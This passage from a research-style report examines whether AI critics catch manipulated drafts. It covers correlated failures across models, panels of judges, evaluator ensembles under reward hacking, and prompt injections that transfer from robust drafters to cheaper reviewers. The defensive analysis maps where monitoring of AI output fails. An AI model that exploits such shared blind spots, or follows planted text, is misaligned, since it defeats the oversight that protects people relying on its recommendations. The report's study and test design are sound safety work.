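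Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gives newer figures that can be used directly in the formula. Among 15 models that included Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average correlation between two models' failures on a mix of subjects was 0.53 within a family and 0.46 across families. On a harder set of questions, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. Choosing a model from another developer therefore lowered the correlation only slightly.

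If the critic failed in 20% of attacked cases, it would catch 80% of the misled drafts if its failures were independent of the drafter's. With a drafter that failed in 10% of cases, it would catch only 17% at a correlation of 0.53, or 25% at 0.46. These figures are only illustrative, since Chen's models answered exam questions from scratch. A critic that can look up Arden's certificate in the register has an authoritative source that the exam questions didn't provide.

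### Overlap among AI reviewers of papers

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compares AI and human peer reviewers of scientific papers. In the study, 45 scientists rated 2,960 separate criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and the rest from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Each model worked alone with the manuscript, any supplementary files and code, and web search.

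The researchers then compared criticisms of the same paper by different reviewers, using a model calibrated against human labels. Two criticisms counted as similar if they made the same point about the same part of the paper. About 21% of pairs from two AI reviewers were similar, compared with about 3% of pairs from two human reviewers. The AI reviewers overlapped more than the human reviewers even though the three AI models came from three different companies.

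An AI criticism and a human criticism were similar in about 5% of pairs, close to the rate for pairs of human criticisms. One AI reviewer covered 27% of a human reviewer's criticisms, and a second human covered 26%. All three AI reviewers together covered 46%. Kim and colleagues conclude that replacing one human reviewer with an AI reduces the panel's diversity only slightly, but that a panel of AI reviewers would probably be considerably less diverse.

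Two reviewers who both spot a real flaw will overlap, so overlap alone does not show that they share errors. Domain experts judged most of the AI criticisms correct. Each AI reviewer could make at most five criticisms, which may have concentrated them on the most obvious points. The result is a reason to worry that reviewers from three companies overlook the same problems, but it does not measure how often they would approve a manipulated draft.

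### Panels of critics

An office worried about correlated errors might add more critics. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven families on a task much like checking a claim against a packet. The models read two sentences and decided whether the first supported the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer from 100 people counted as correct.

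The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. Kohli converts this into a number of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

where $k$ is the number of judges. Nine judges were worth 2.2 independent ones, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the 1,000 items, and its best single member on 71.8%.

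All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. About half of these shared errors were mistaken verdicts of "contradiction". A panel of tender critics with the same tendency would unanimously send back sound drafts. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so the errors are probably more frequent than they would be with a register extract. But the level of human disagreement on each item explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall from independent voting. The panel included older models such as GPT-4o, and newer models could be either more alike or less alike.

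#### What pairwise correlation leaves out

Even exact pairwise correlations don't determine how often three or more models all fail together. Suppose that each of three critics misses half the manipulated drafts, and that no pair's misses are correlated. If the misses are fully independent, all three critics miss the same draft 12.5% of the time. But if either exactly one critic or all three miss each draft, with the four possible patterns equally likely, all three miss it 25% of the time, even though each critic still misses half the drafts and every pairwise correlation is still zero.

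Chen proves this in general and shows that it matters in practice. All 67 models in a larger test failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), whereas a standard calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. The true rate is uncertain with only 17 problems, but the gap persisted under several other methods of calculation. An office with several critics should therefore count how often all of them pass a manipulated draft.

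#### Errors that every critic shares

Disagreement within a panel can't reveal an error that all its members share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove this for judges that give scores, where each score combines the true quality with the judge's error. Suppose three critics each give the draft for Brook 8 out of 10. The draft might deserve an 8, or it might deserve a 3 and all three critics scored it 5 points too high. The scores are identical in both cases, so the office can't tell which is true by analyzing them.

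The answer has to come from a source outside the panel, which in the tender could be the registrar. Another model is a poor substitute, because Afrin and Shihab show that random errors in the outside standard look exactly like an error shared by the panel. Their correction uses two outside standards whose errors are unrelated, such as an exact software check and a separate judge.

In their own tests, with 80 pairs of answers to arithmetic problems, the guarantee they calculated was valid but too loose to be useful. They estimate that a useful one would take around 100,000 pairs. They used small models, so the size of the shared errors in current models is still unknown.

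#### More checks in a row

Han considers a sequence of critics, all of which a draft must pass. In one calculated example, half the drafts are wrong and each of five critics catches 70% of the wrong ones. If the critics are independent, 0.24% of the drafts that pass all five are wrong. If the correlation between critics is 0.3, 4.7% of the drafts that pass are wrong, about 20 times the share.

The later checks achieve less because the first critic removes the wrong drafts that are easy to recognize, and most of the wrong drafts that remain are ones this kind of critic tends to miss. If an office has 20 manipulated drafts and this kind of critic never catches five of them, at least five will pass however many similar critics the office adds. Han also shows that a long sequence of checks can make matters worse when it rejects sound drafts faster than it removes the remaining bad ones.

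A simulation in *VStress* (2026) suggests that a majority vote helps less when the checks share a cause of error. A single check had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on right and wrong answers) of 66%. A majority vote of five raised this to 77% when the errors were independent, but only to 71% when a common prompt caused some of them. When the simulated errors were strongly aligned, as an adversary might arrange, the vote did slightly worse than one check. Han's and *VStress*'s figures come from calculation and simulation, not from tests of a real panel facing planted text.

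### Planted text that works on more than one model

There is direct evidence that the same prompt injections can work on different models. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) reports that attacks that had succeeded on GPT-5 also succeeded on other models 82.5% of the time on average. For attacks that had succeeded on DeepSeek-R1, a less robust model, the rate was only 39.1%. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports the same pattern in a public competition. The 44 attacks that had succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5, one of the most robust models in the competition, had success rates between 44% and 81% on the other models.

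This is a problem for a common way of saving money, in which a strong model drafts and a cheaper one reviews. An attack that succeeds against a robust drafter is likely to succeed against a weaker reviewer that reads the same text, whoever made the reviewer. Both studies tested attacks on agents that were carrying out tasks, so a reviewer with the narrower job of checking a draft might be more resistant.

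How a model receives the text also matters. *INFUSE* (2026) took attacks that had worked on coding agents in one simple software setup and repeated them in Claude Code and Codex with the same model, task and attack. Only 102 of 456 (22.4%) worked again. Some of the drop may be chance, because an attack that works once can fail on a second attempt in the same setup. But the result is consistent with the idea that the same model can be misled in one role and not in another.

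When planted text has manipulated a recommendation, giving the critic different information therefore seems to help more than using a different model, as long as the planted text is outside the packet. No single experiment has varied both the critic's model and its access to the planted text, so this ranking is a judgment from separate studies.

### Measuring independence on manipulated cases

Han argues that a critic must be tested on the drafter's own errors, because it can be excellent at catching errors from other sources and poor at catching the drafter's. A test for manipulation therefore needs drafts that planted text has changed. Researchers can find them by running the drafter on each case with and without the planted text, several times to allow for chance, and keeping the wrong drafts from cases where the drafter errs only when the text is present. The benchmark by Huang and colleagues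 would also suit this test.

In a hypothetical test, planted text misleads the drafter in 50 of 500 tenders, and the critic passes 25 of the resulting drafts. For the other 450 tenders, the researchers write the manipulated draft the attacker wanted, and the critic passes 75. The critic's overall catch rate is therefore 80%, but it catches only half of the drafts the drafter wrote when misled. The correlation between the drafter being misled and the critic passing the manipulated draft is 0.25. The office needs the catch rate on the drafter's real failures, but with only 50 of them the 95% interval is roughly 37% to 63%. If a drafter is rarely misled, it must be tested on a great many attacks before anyone can judge its critic.

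Two models should each review their own misled drafts and the other's, to separate the effect of using a different model from the effect of using a more capable one. The next table uses invented numbers to show the share of misled drafts that each critic passes.

| | Drafts by model A | Drafts by model B |
|---|---|---|
| Critic A | 40% | 30% |
| Critic B | 20% | 30% |

If an office that drafts with model A switched its critic from A to B, the pass rate would fall from 40% to 20%. Only 10 of those 20 points would come from using a different model, because each critic passes 10 points more of its own model's drafts than of the other's. The other 10 would come from B being the better critic, so the office would be wrong to credit the whole improvement to independence.

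The same test should give each critic the packet alone in one version and the packet with the planted text in another. That would show whether the office gains more from changing the model or from withholding the text. Each version should also include sound drafts so that the researchers can measure false alarms. If the office lets the drafter revise until the critic approves the draft, the researchers should score both the first and final drafts, because each revision is another chance for a manipulated recommendation to pass review through an error that the drafter and critic share.
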